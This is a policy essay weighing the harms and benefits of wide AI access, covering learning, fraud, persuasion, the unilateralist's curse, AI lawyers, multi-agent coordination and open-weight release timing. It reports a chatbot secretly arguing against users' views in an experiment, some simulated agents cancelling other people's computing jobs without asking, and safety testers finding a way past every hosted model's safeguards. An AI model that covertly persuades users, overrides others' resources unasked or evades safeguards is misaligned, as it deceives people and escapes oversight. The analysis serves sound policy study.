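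Even an ordinary chatbot can help people who are trying to learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and kept the advantage a week later. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

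AI seems to do the most damage when pupils use it for homework. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* describes research on 26,811 secondary pupils in central China. Those who used AI finished their homework in 45 minutes instead of 64 and got marks 18 per cent higher, but within six months they scored 20 per cent lower than other pupils on closed-book exams. The pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little, as we would expect if the harm came from skipping the work.

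### Does AI help the weak or the strong?

Wide access to AI would reduce inequality as well as raise the average if it helped the least able most, but the evidence on that is mixed. In Noy and Zhang's study, the weaker writers caught up. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained more. Google and Fab AI estimate that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one the same distance above gained about 0.45. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in Tennessee. In Maryland, the harm was larger for students whose parents hadn't gone to university, while in China the high achievers were among those who lost most.

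Much of this makes sense if we separate having AI do a task from learning to do it. When AI writes the finished text, bad writers do almost as well as good ones. When people have to learn from a model, or decide which of its suggestions to believe, those who already know something about the subject have an advantage. The Chinese high achievers fit this explanation too, since pupils who had been learning a lot from homework have more to lose by skipping it. But the studies differ in many other ways, so the explanation could easily be wrong.

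If this is right, unskilled criminals should be among the people AI helps most. A pupil who lets AI write his essay misses what the essay was meant to teach him, but a fraudster who lets AI write his letter loses nothing, because he only needs the letter. In most ordinary crime, the criminal likewise needs the result and not the skill.

### What fraudsters take

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, has the best official figures on AI and fraud. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of the total. They reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints. Fake investments, often promoted with invented videos of celebrities or company heads, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams that cloned the voice of a relative in trouble, which get a lot of news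 coverage, accounted for just over $5 million.

These figures miss two groups of victims. Many people never report a fraud, because they are embarrassed or expect nothing to come of it. Others report it without knowing that AI was involved, and the FBI thinks this is true of many victims of investment scams. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for the first group. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimate of $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI. This is seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times what people reported. The federation therefore seems to have scaled everything up by the same factor, which doesn't account for victims who didn't know that AI was involved.

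Fraudsters who used AI might have stolen some of the money without it. The FBI says that criminal organisations in South-East Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. A gang that already makes captives write messages all day gains less from AI that can write them than a scammer working alone does. Total losses were also growing before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

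| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew fastest in percentage terms before criminals had chatbots, but the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows how large those increases would have been without AI. The FBI didn't record AI as a category in earlier years, so its figures can't yet show a trend in AI-related fraud. Still, the table doesn't suggest that AI suddenly made fraud easy.

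### Pictures that cost $9,866

Some people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, often from an ordinary photograph. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Victims may not know that an image exists, and those who do have good reasons not to tell an official.

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, in which somebody threatens to publish sexual pictures unless the victim sends money or more pictures. More than 11,000 came from people under 20. The FBI doesn't say how many of the submissions involved AI. But the criminal sometimes begins by claiming that he already has a revealing picture, and AI lets him make one. Never having sent anyone such a picture therefore doesn't protect people as well as it did.

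A separate count in the report includes 214 complaints about crimes against children that mentioned AI. Reported losses in these complaints totaled $9,866, or about $46 each. That total is an accurate record of the money lost, but adding up the harms of AI this way would give these crimes almost no weight because it doesn't measure what happened to the children.

### One conversation or eight weeks

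Political persuasion is harder to classify as a harm, since politics is mostly persuasion. It becomes harmful when the persuader lies or hides what he is doing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That ability could help both charities and fraudsters raise money from strangers.

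Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) found a much milder effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

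The second number shows that the two papers don't really conflict. In both papers, AI can persuade people who sit down to argue with it. The secret version probably failed because people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. They want help with a letter or a recipe, and the chatbot can't keep bringing up tariffs without users noticing. It also has to argue gently to stay hidden, whereas in an open debate it can use its best arguments and answer each objection.

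So the danger depends on getting people into the conversation. A propagandist can't secretly adjust the chatbot on somebody else's phone. The company that owns the chatbot could, but it would apparently gain little from a slant of this kind. LeCun's fear that a few companies will decide what whole populations believe looks slightly less urgent after this experiment, though it tested only one policy for two months. Even 1 point can matter, because elections are sometimes closer than that. A fraudster can start a conversation more easily, since he can offer love or a fortune, and once someone replies, he can use AI in the setting where it persuades best.

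### Adding it up

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Most people pay nothing for AI, so prices are a poor measure of its value to them. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead asked Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024, they reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025.

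This surplus is about 15 times the estimated $6.3 billion lost to fraud that used AI. Losses would outweigh it only if AI were responsible for about two-thirds of the $148 billion that Americans are thought to lose to all online crime. Many more people use AI now than in 2024, so the surplus has probably grown.

The surplus estimate has flaws too. People tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The estimate also counts the value of AI to a pupil who learns less because it does his homework, and to a fraudster who uses it to write for him. It leaves out the benefit to a patient whose doctor makes fewer mistakes because of AI. None of these flaws seems likely to change the answer by a factor of 15, so the compensation claim looks true for effects that people can value in money, at least in the United States.

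Effects on learning could in principle be counted in money, since people who know more tend to earn more, but trials conflict on whether AI helps or harms learning. The harms from sexual images and secret persuasion can't be included without inventing a price for them, yet leaving them out counts them as zero, which is certainly wrong. We can only say that the monetary surplus is large and then ask whether a gain of that kind could make up for these harms.

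The gains and losses also fall on different people. The average user gains about $1,200 a year. People over 60 made 14 per cent of the complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI but suffered 39 per cent of the losses. They lost an average of about $112,000 each, more than 90 times the average user's yearly gain. Many of the victims may never have used a chatbot, and a girl whose classmates share a fake picture of her gains nothing from it.

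A change passes a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks if the winners gain enough that they could fully repay the losers and still be better off. On fraud losses alone, AI passes easily, because 82 million users could repay the whole $6.3 billion for about $77 a year each, less than they say a single month of AI is worth to them. But the test doesn't require anybody to pay, and in practice most victims bear the loss themselves, however much other people gain from AI.

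A large total benefit also doesn't justify every use of AI. Nobody has to accept fake nude pictures of schoolgirls to keep mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone if developers can prevent the pictures without losing the lessons. Harmful and legitimate uses are fairly easy to tell apart when they involve sexual images, and refusing to undress people in photographs sacrifices almost nothing of value. Fraud is much harder to separate from legitimate use, because the letter a scammer requests can be harmless in itself.

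The sum also compares having generative AI with having none, a choice nobody faces any more. Somebody who lost the newest model but kept last year's would give up much less than $98 a month. The fraudster would lose little too, since models have been able to write a convincing letter from a bank for years. Everyday benefits and crimes come largely from AI that is already widely available, so we can't infer much from them about what would happen if a billion people got the next and most capable model.

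## Can wide access do harm when everyone means well?

People with good intentions can do a great deal of damage, though the argument over wide access is usually about whether a good majority can outweigh or stop a bad minority. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, and one person's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

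*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would be good for everyone. A harmful action happens as soon as one person wrongly thinks it is good, however many others have decided against it, so the outcome depends on the judgment of the most optimistic person.

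Suppose 20 laboratories each discover how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the method would help vaccine designers, but it would help attackers more. Each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication would do more good than harm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64 per cent, although nobody is malicious and each laboratory is right 95 per cent of the time. The same formula made an attack nearly certain when enough people each had a small chance of wanting one. Here the small chance is of making a mistake.

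In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person estimates an action's true value with some random error. If the action's harm equals the typical error, each person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for beneficial, and among four people there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. People misjudge a more harmful action less often, but in a large enough group someone is still likely to. If the harm is three times the typical error, only about one person in 740 gets it wrong, yet among 1,000 people there is a 74 per cent chance that somebody goes ahead.

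AI could improve people's judgement, but it also increases the number of people who can act. If it halved each laboratory's chance of mistakenly publishing but raised the number of capable laboratories from 20 to 200, the chance that at least one would publish would rise from 64 to more than 99 per cent. To keep that chance at about 64 per cent, AI would have to cut each laboratory's chance of a mistake to a tenth of its original level.

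### Leaving the decision to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasons, but this may not settle the disagreement, and it is impossible if they don't know who the others are. It can also be self-defeating when the dispute is about whether to share the information at all.

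Someone who can't consult the others can still consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour of acting. If 19 equally competent laboratories looked at similar evidence and held back, the twentieth has probably missed something. Someone in this position should therefore act only if the benefits look large, and should require larger benefits when more people could act.

People can also leave the decision to the group while privately disagreeing with it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would avoid the curse, though a majority vote is better because it fails only if many people are wrong at once. With 20 laboratories and independent mistakes, the chance that 11 or more would wrongly vote to publish is about one in two billion. Real scientists read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the true chance would be higher, but probably still far below 64 per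 cent.

American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February. A billion chatbot users can't meet to agree on guidelines, but they could follow another of the paper's suggestions and act only if they think most of the people able to do the same thing would approve. However, someone working alone with an AI model may not realise that anyone else has had the same idea.

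### The case for mavericks

The same arithmetic applies to good ideas. If publishing would be beneficial and each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of recognising this, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will publish. A majority vote would almost certainly block publication. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

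Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been true in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suspect that people remember the cases where acting alone turned out well better than the cases where it turned out badly. They also say that past societies may have discouraged dissent too strongly, so the unilateralist's curse may have moved the amount of dissent closer to the right level.

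The curse also applies to vetoes. If each of 20 officials can veto a beneficial project and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the project fails 64 per cent of the time. Requiring more people's permission is therefore not always safer.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that many institutions already contain the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little harm, because later tests will probably expose its side effects. Society even benefits from entrepreneurs who overrate their chances, since a few of them turn out to be right. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. This seems a sensible way to reconcile the two views. Wide access produces more good surprises and more bad ones, and the good outweighs the bad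 where somebody can stop a bad idea after it has started, as when a start-up closes. Nobody can do that once the details of a virus have been published.

### A lawyer on each side

Good intentions also don't prevent harm when people want things they can't all have. Two honest people can each believe they deserve to win a lawsuit, and anything that helps one win hurts the other. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg expects justice to become fairer and more efficient once everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Human lawyers provide some evidence on whether that would happen.

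From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey settled many pay disputes with police officers and firefighters by having an arbitrator choose either the employer's offer or the union's. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (2013), Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl examined 814 of these cases. The table shows how often the employer won.

| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
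| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

The union and the employer each did better with a lawyer, whether or not the other side had one. But when both had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the union had paid roughly $5,000 in legal fees and the employer up to $15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues couldn't assign lawyers at random, so the lawyers may have had stronger cases. They also found signs that lawyers helped in the system's early years by moderating their clients' biases.

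The table supports part of Zuckerberg's argument. A union without a lawyer was at a severe disadvantage against an employer who had one, and giving the union a lawyer removed most of that disadvantage. But there is no sign that outcomes were different when both sides had lawyers than when neither did. If AI lawyers cost nothing, this might not matter, because neither side would be paying to cancel out the other's lawyer.

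In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that giving everyone an AI lawyer would be free, because when legal work gets cheaper, each side can do more of it to keep up with the other. Computers made documents easier to search, but they also gave lawyers far more documents to demand. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for each page shown at trial. A defender of AI lawyers could answer that more work leads to better decisions. Curl and colleagues reply that lawyers sometimes win by making a case too expensive for their opponents to continue, which doesn't help a judge find the truth.

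Universal access to AI should improve the accuracy of court rulings most where one side now has no help and the judge has time to consider what both sides submit. More than 70 per cent of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. An AI model that helped them reply would give the court facts it now never hears. In a dispute between two corporations with 40 lawyers each, AI would probably give the judge more to read without making the ruling much more accurate.

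American federal courts already show some of both effects. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy report that the share of civil cases involving people without lawyers rose from a steady 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in 2025. By mid-2025, these cases were generating 158 per cent more docket entries per court, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23 per cent per case. People without lawyers still won outright less than 1 per cent of the time, but early settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Presumably at least some of those people got something they wouldn't have got otherwise.

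Complaints that appear to be written with AI don't seem to do better than others. In *The New Pro Se* (2026), Cohen-Sasson found that these complaints cited more legal authorities than similar ones without signs of AI, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, and neither study can show that AI caused the rise in filings. Even so, one litigant, a software manager with no legal training, called AI "a game changer" in the Law360 Pulse article *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

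### Cover letters that anyone can write

A job applicant who uses AI to improve a cover letter means no harm. But employers used to learn something from a carefully tailored letter, because writing one took effort and ability. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on work histories, which presumably hurts people applying for their first job.

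*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses a model of a crowded job market to estimate what happens when written applications stop conveying useful information. The total benefit to workers and employers falls by only 1 per cent, with workers bearing most of the loss, but employers hire more lower-ability workers and fewer higher-ability ones. The result might be better in a less crowded market, where AI could help people explain why a particular job suits them.

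### Reports of flaws that don't exist

AI sometimes creates extra work for the people who have to read what it helps others write. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions after receiving about five times the usual number, many of them written with AI. Its editors could reject a bad story quickly, but checking a report of a security flaw takes much longer.

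Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports his team had received that year were AI-generated junk. About 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. A false report could contain plausible function names and a confident technical explanation of an attack, so several people had to examine the code before they could dismiss it. If three people each spend an hour on every report, and one report in 20 is genuine, they spend 60 person-hours to find one flaw, including 57 on false reports.

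Few of the senders seem to have wanted to damage curl. Some probably hoped to help, and others wanted the reward the project paid for real flaws. Senders lost almost nothing if a report was wrong, so it could be worth sending even if it was very unlikely to be right. Stenberg's team stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

Searching for flaws used to require some training, which limited how many people sent reports. Happe, Cito and Wachter observe in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that AI has sharply reduced the skill people need to use tools for this work. Someone who can't find a flaw without AI often can't tell whether the AI has found one either. Better models should produce fewer false reports, but a project can still receive more true ones than its volunteers have time to handle, as happened with Anthropic's reports. The open-source principle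 that many eyeballs make bugs shallow therefore depends on someone having time to check the reports.

### An agent for each person

People are beginning to let AI agents compete for things on their behalf. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen simulated four settings in which several people needed the same limited resource: a computing budget, a queue for adding code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In some runs, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In others, one agent served everybody.

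Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. With the model Claude Opus 5, they got 30 per cent of the best possible result for the computing budget, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent. In the code queue, the figures were 81 and 92 per cent. The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent had to book each urgent patient in time and find another appointment for whoever lost a place. Separate agents managed this for about 71 per cent of urgent patients and a single agent for 84 per cent. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

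Much of the trouble was poor coordination. When groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request but often ordered before reading it. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without asking. The group usually did better when this happened, though the people whose computing jobs were affected may not have welcomed it.

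Simple rules helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, and 73 per cent succeeded when the Opus 5 agents couldn't order until they had read their messages. In the clinic, better instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95 per cent, above the single agent's. So separate agents don't have to do worse, but somebody has to set the rules, and people whose agents meet online may have no shared manager to do that.

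A simulation like this can show that a group can do badly even when nobody in it means harm. The models and the requests stayed the same, so the difference came from how the agents were organised. The simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers designed the 77 scenarios to make requests conflict, and no real user was there to notice a mistake and step in. The researchers also decided what counted as a good result and gave the single agent the job of serving everyone. Outside a simulation, people may disagree about what is good for the group, which is Zuckerberg's objection to relying on one benevolent superintelligence.

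Agents built on the same model can also fail by thinking alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow a routing tip, made nearly all the agents take the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

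The unilateralist's curse is worst when people make different mistakes. If all 20 laboratories took the same model's advice, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one publishes could fall from 64 per cent back towards 5 per cent. On the roads, though, following the same advice does harm, because drivers get home sooner when some of them choose differently.

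## Does restricting access delay the people it is meant to stop?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model delays only the people who can't get the same capability some other way. An intelligence service might steal the model or build its own, but a small hospital has to wait until somebody offers it one. A common objection to restricting AI is that attackers will soon get the same capability elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes this objection about Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders. He thinks the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries have concluded that nobody can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users any longer, and he agrees with them.

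The objection that people denied access will turn to substitutes is a good one against restrictions aimed at states. It is much weaker for the lone attackers Amodei fears, because they have almost no substitutes until somebody publishes a comparable model.

### Four ways to release a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four choices for a laboratory that already has a dual-use model: offer only hosted access, give selected defenders the model early and publish the weights later, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Safeguards on published weights hardly matter to a skilled attacker, who can remove them, but they may deter someone who is merely angry or curious and doesn't know how to remove them.

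The time between announcing a model and publishing its weights varies widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on the day of the announcement in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In Commey's version of early access for defenders, the head start ends when the laboratory publishes the weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI ended the head starts they gave defenders by offering the public a hosted model.

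### What would have happened anyway

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. A reviewer would first name a specific threat, then work out what attackers can already do with search engines and closed models, and which defences already exist. Spam filters, for example, screen phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The reviewer would then ask what the open model adds to the threat and how easily people could defend against it. Kapoor and colleagues also trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that anyone can adapt them and nobody can easily monitor them.

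*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that this depends partly on whether attackers could use the knowledge and would get it anyway, and on whether defenders could understand it, find a fix and get that fix to everyone who needs it. They warn AI researchers not to assume that publication helps defenders just because it often does in computer security.

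"Anyway" can mean next week or in ten years, and the wait can differ from person to person, so Commey replaces the word with a waiting time for each group.

### Two waiting times

Suppose the laboratory restricts its model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, look for an adequate substitute and find one at a rate $\lambda_S$ per year. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, find one at a rate $\lambda_D$. The average wait is $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance that a group has a substitute by time $t$ is

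$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

In Commey's main example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda_S = 0.95$ per year and defenders at $\lambda_D = 0.70$. Adversaries therefore wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders have a substitute. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

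When a group has several routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add together. If a state could build its own model at a rate of 2 per year, steal one at a rate of 1 and download a foreign one at a rate of 1, the total would be 4 per year, or an average wait of three months. Preventing all theft would lengthen the wait only to four months. Defenders tend to have fewer routes, partly because a defender such as a hospital can't lawfully use stolen weights or buy access under a false name.

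Commey then adds up each group's access over time, counting later years for less. Compared with what it would have had if the laboratory had published immediately, a group under restriction gets the share

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which later years lose weight. This share rises with $\lambda$, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S$ is greater than $\lambda_D$. With $\rho$ at 0.35, Commey's baseline, adversaries get 73 per cent and defenders 67 per cent.

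Restriction still takes away 27 per cent of adversaries' access and 33 per cent of defenders' access. Whether that favours publishing depends on what each group does with a model. On these figures, restriction would be worthwhile if a year of access for adversaries did more than about 1.24 times as much harm as a year of access for defenders prevented. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Publishing then gives adversaries more additional capability after a year than it gives defenders, even though most adversaries would have had a substitute by then.

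If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting access does not deprive it of that capability and may leave defenders worse equipped. The case for restriction would then depend on what it prevents other people from doing, or on avoiding irreversible losses.

### People with no other route

Commey puts opportunistic attackers, whose $\lambda$ is close to zero, in a separate group because they can't steal weights or train a model. If a model is equally useful to everyone, the capability that publishing adds for a group after $t$ years is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$, the chance that the group would otherwise still lack access. The table applies this to one year. The middle rows use Commey's baseline rates, and the rates for the state and the lone attacker are invented.

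| Who | Average wait for a substitute | Has one within a year | Share of the full gain that publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ($\lambda = 4$) | 3 months | 98% | 2% |
| Sophisticated adversary ($\lambda = 0.95$) | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defender ($\lambda = 0.70$) | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Lone attacker ($\lambda = 0.05$) | 20 years | 5% | 95% |

Restricting access delays lone attackers most and states least. "They will get it anyway" is therefore a reasonable objection about Russian or Chinese intelligence, but it doesn't rebut Amodei's argument about disturbed loners. A state that could release a plague also has more to lose from one than a loner does.

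The constant rate in the last row is the least realistic assumption here. A lone attacker's chance of getting a comparable model is nearly zero every day until somebody publishes one, and then it is nearly certain. Commey assumes that each group's wait is independent of the others' and acknowledges that this rules out shared shocks, but a single publication can end the wait for every group at once. The useful delay therefore lasts until the first developer publishes something equally capable, which means the least cautious developer decides for all of them, as with the 20 laboratories in the unilateralist's curse.

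### Ninety-three days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months on its own index for the first five months of 2026.

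The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across several subjects and that Chinese models were losing ground. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

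These figures could be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka adds that the big laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind the best existing model is longer than 93 days. The gap can also be overestimated if the company that hosts an open model for a tester runs it badly, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underrated the open models.

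A few months can also make a large difference in ability. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the newest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models built attacks that give the attacker full control, the most serious kind, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. Uren was therefore premature in calling the debate over Mythos moot a month earlier.

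None of these tests measured help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other subjects. If the lag in biology is also three to eight months, a developer that keeps a model from lone attackers delays them by roughly that long. In the earlier invented example, AI added 9,000 expected deaths a year if each attack would kill a million people. A six-month delay would save about 4,500 lives, or 450,000 if each attack would kill 100 million. The delay also recurs with each new model. As long as the lag holds, the most dangerous AI that anyone can download stays several months behind the best hosted model, and defenders can use the hosted one to learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

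### From a data centre to a desk

People who download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, more than a small hospital or a lone attacker is likely to own. An attacker could rent time on someone else's machines, but their owner might notice what he was doing. This protection is temporary, because small models catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of the best AI. A dangerous capability might therefore reach open-weight models within months and home computers some time later. Until it runs on a home computer, a lone attacker would need someone else's machines to use it.

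Prices are falling too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, so a fairer comparison uses tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved. Those cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. Epoch AI reported in October that a newer open model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

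Cheap models make the most difference to criminals who repeat the same crime many times. A fraudster with 10,000 targets would spend $10,000 at a dollar each, but only $200 at two cents each. The $85 cost probably wouldn't deter someone planning to die in a massacre.

### How long a head start has to be

A delay does little good unless defenders use it. Commey works out the chance that a defender who gets the model early puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If the head start lasts $\tau$ years and defenders finish at a rate $\mu$ per year, the chance is

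$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the adversary's rate. The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if the head start never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it does end.

| Defender's average time | Adversary's average wait | Head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
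| 5 months ($\mu = 2.5$) | 13 months ($\lambda = 0.95$) | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months ($\mu = 2.5$) | 13 months ($\lambda = 0.95$) | 2 months | 32% |
| 2 years ($\mu = 0.5$) | 3 months ($\lambda = 4$) | 1 year | 11% |
| 3 months ($\mu = 4$) | 3 months ($\lambda = 4$) | 1 year | 50% |

In the 11 per cent case, even an endless head start would raise the defender's chance of finishing in time only to one in nine, because the adversary usually finds a substitute long before then. If the defender took three months instead of two years, the chance would be 50 per cent. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to a fixed date. Anthropic's first group of defenders had about two months before the public got a version of Mythos.

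If a lone attacker has no substitute for the restricted model, a defender who needs five months on average to develop a fix would finish within a one-year head start 92 per cent of the time. But this assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model during the year, that the fix works, and that no defender leaks the model. In biology, the fix might be a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet, and five months would be very fast for that.

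### How well safeguards hold

A lone attacker doesn't need a substitute if he can persuade the hosted model to help him, so the length of the delay also depends on the safeguards. In its December 2025 report on AI trends, UK AISI said that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but that for some hosted models the time this took had risen from minutes to hours between one model and the next. Most would-be attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers, and they risk losing their accounts if the developer notices repeated attempts. The developer can also repair a weakness once it learns of one.

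Safeguards on open models did little to hinder AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals never lasted long, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

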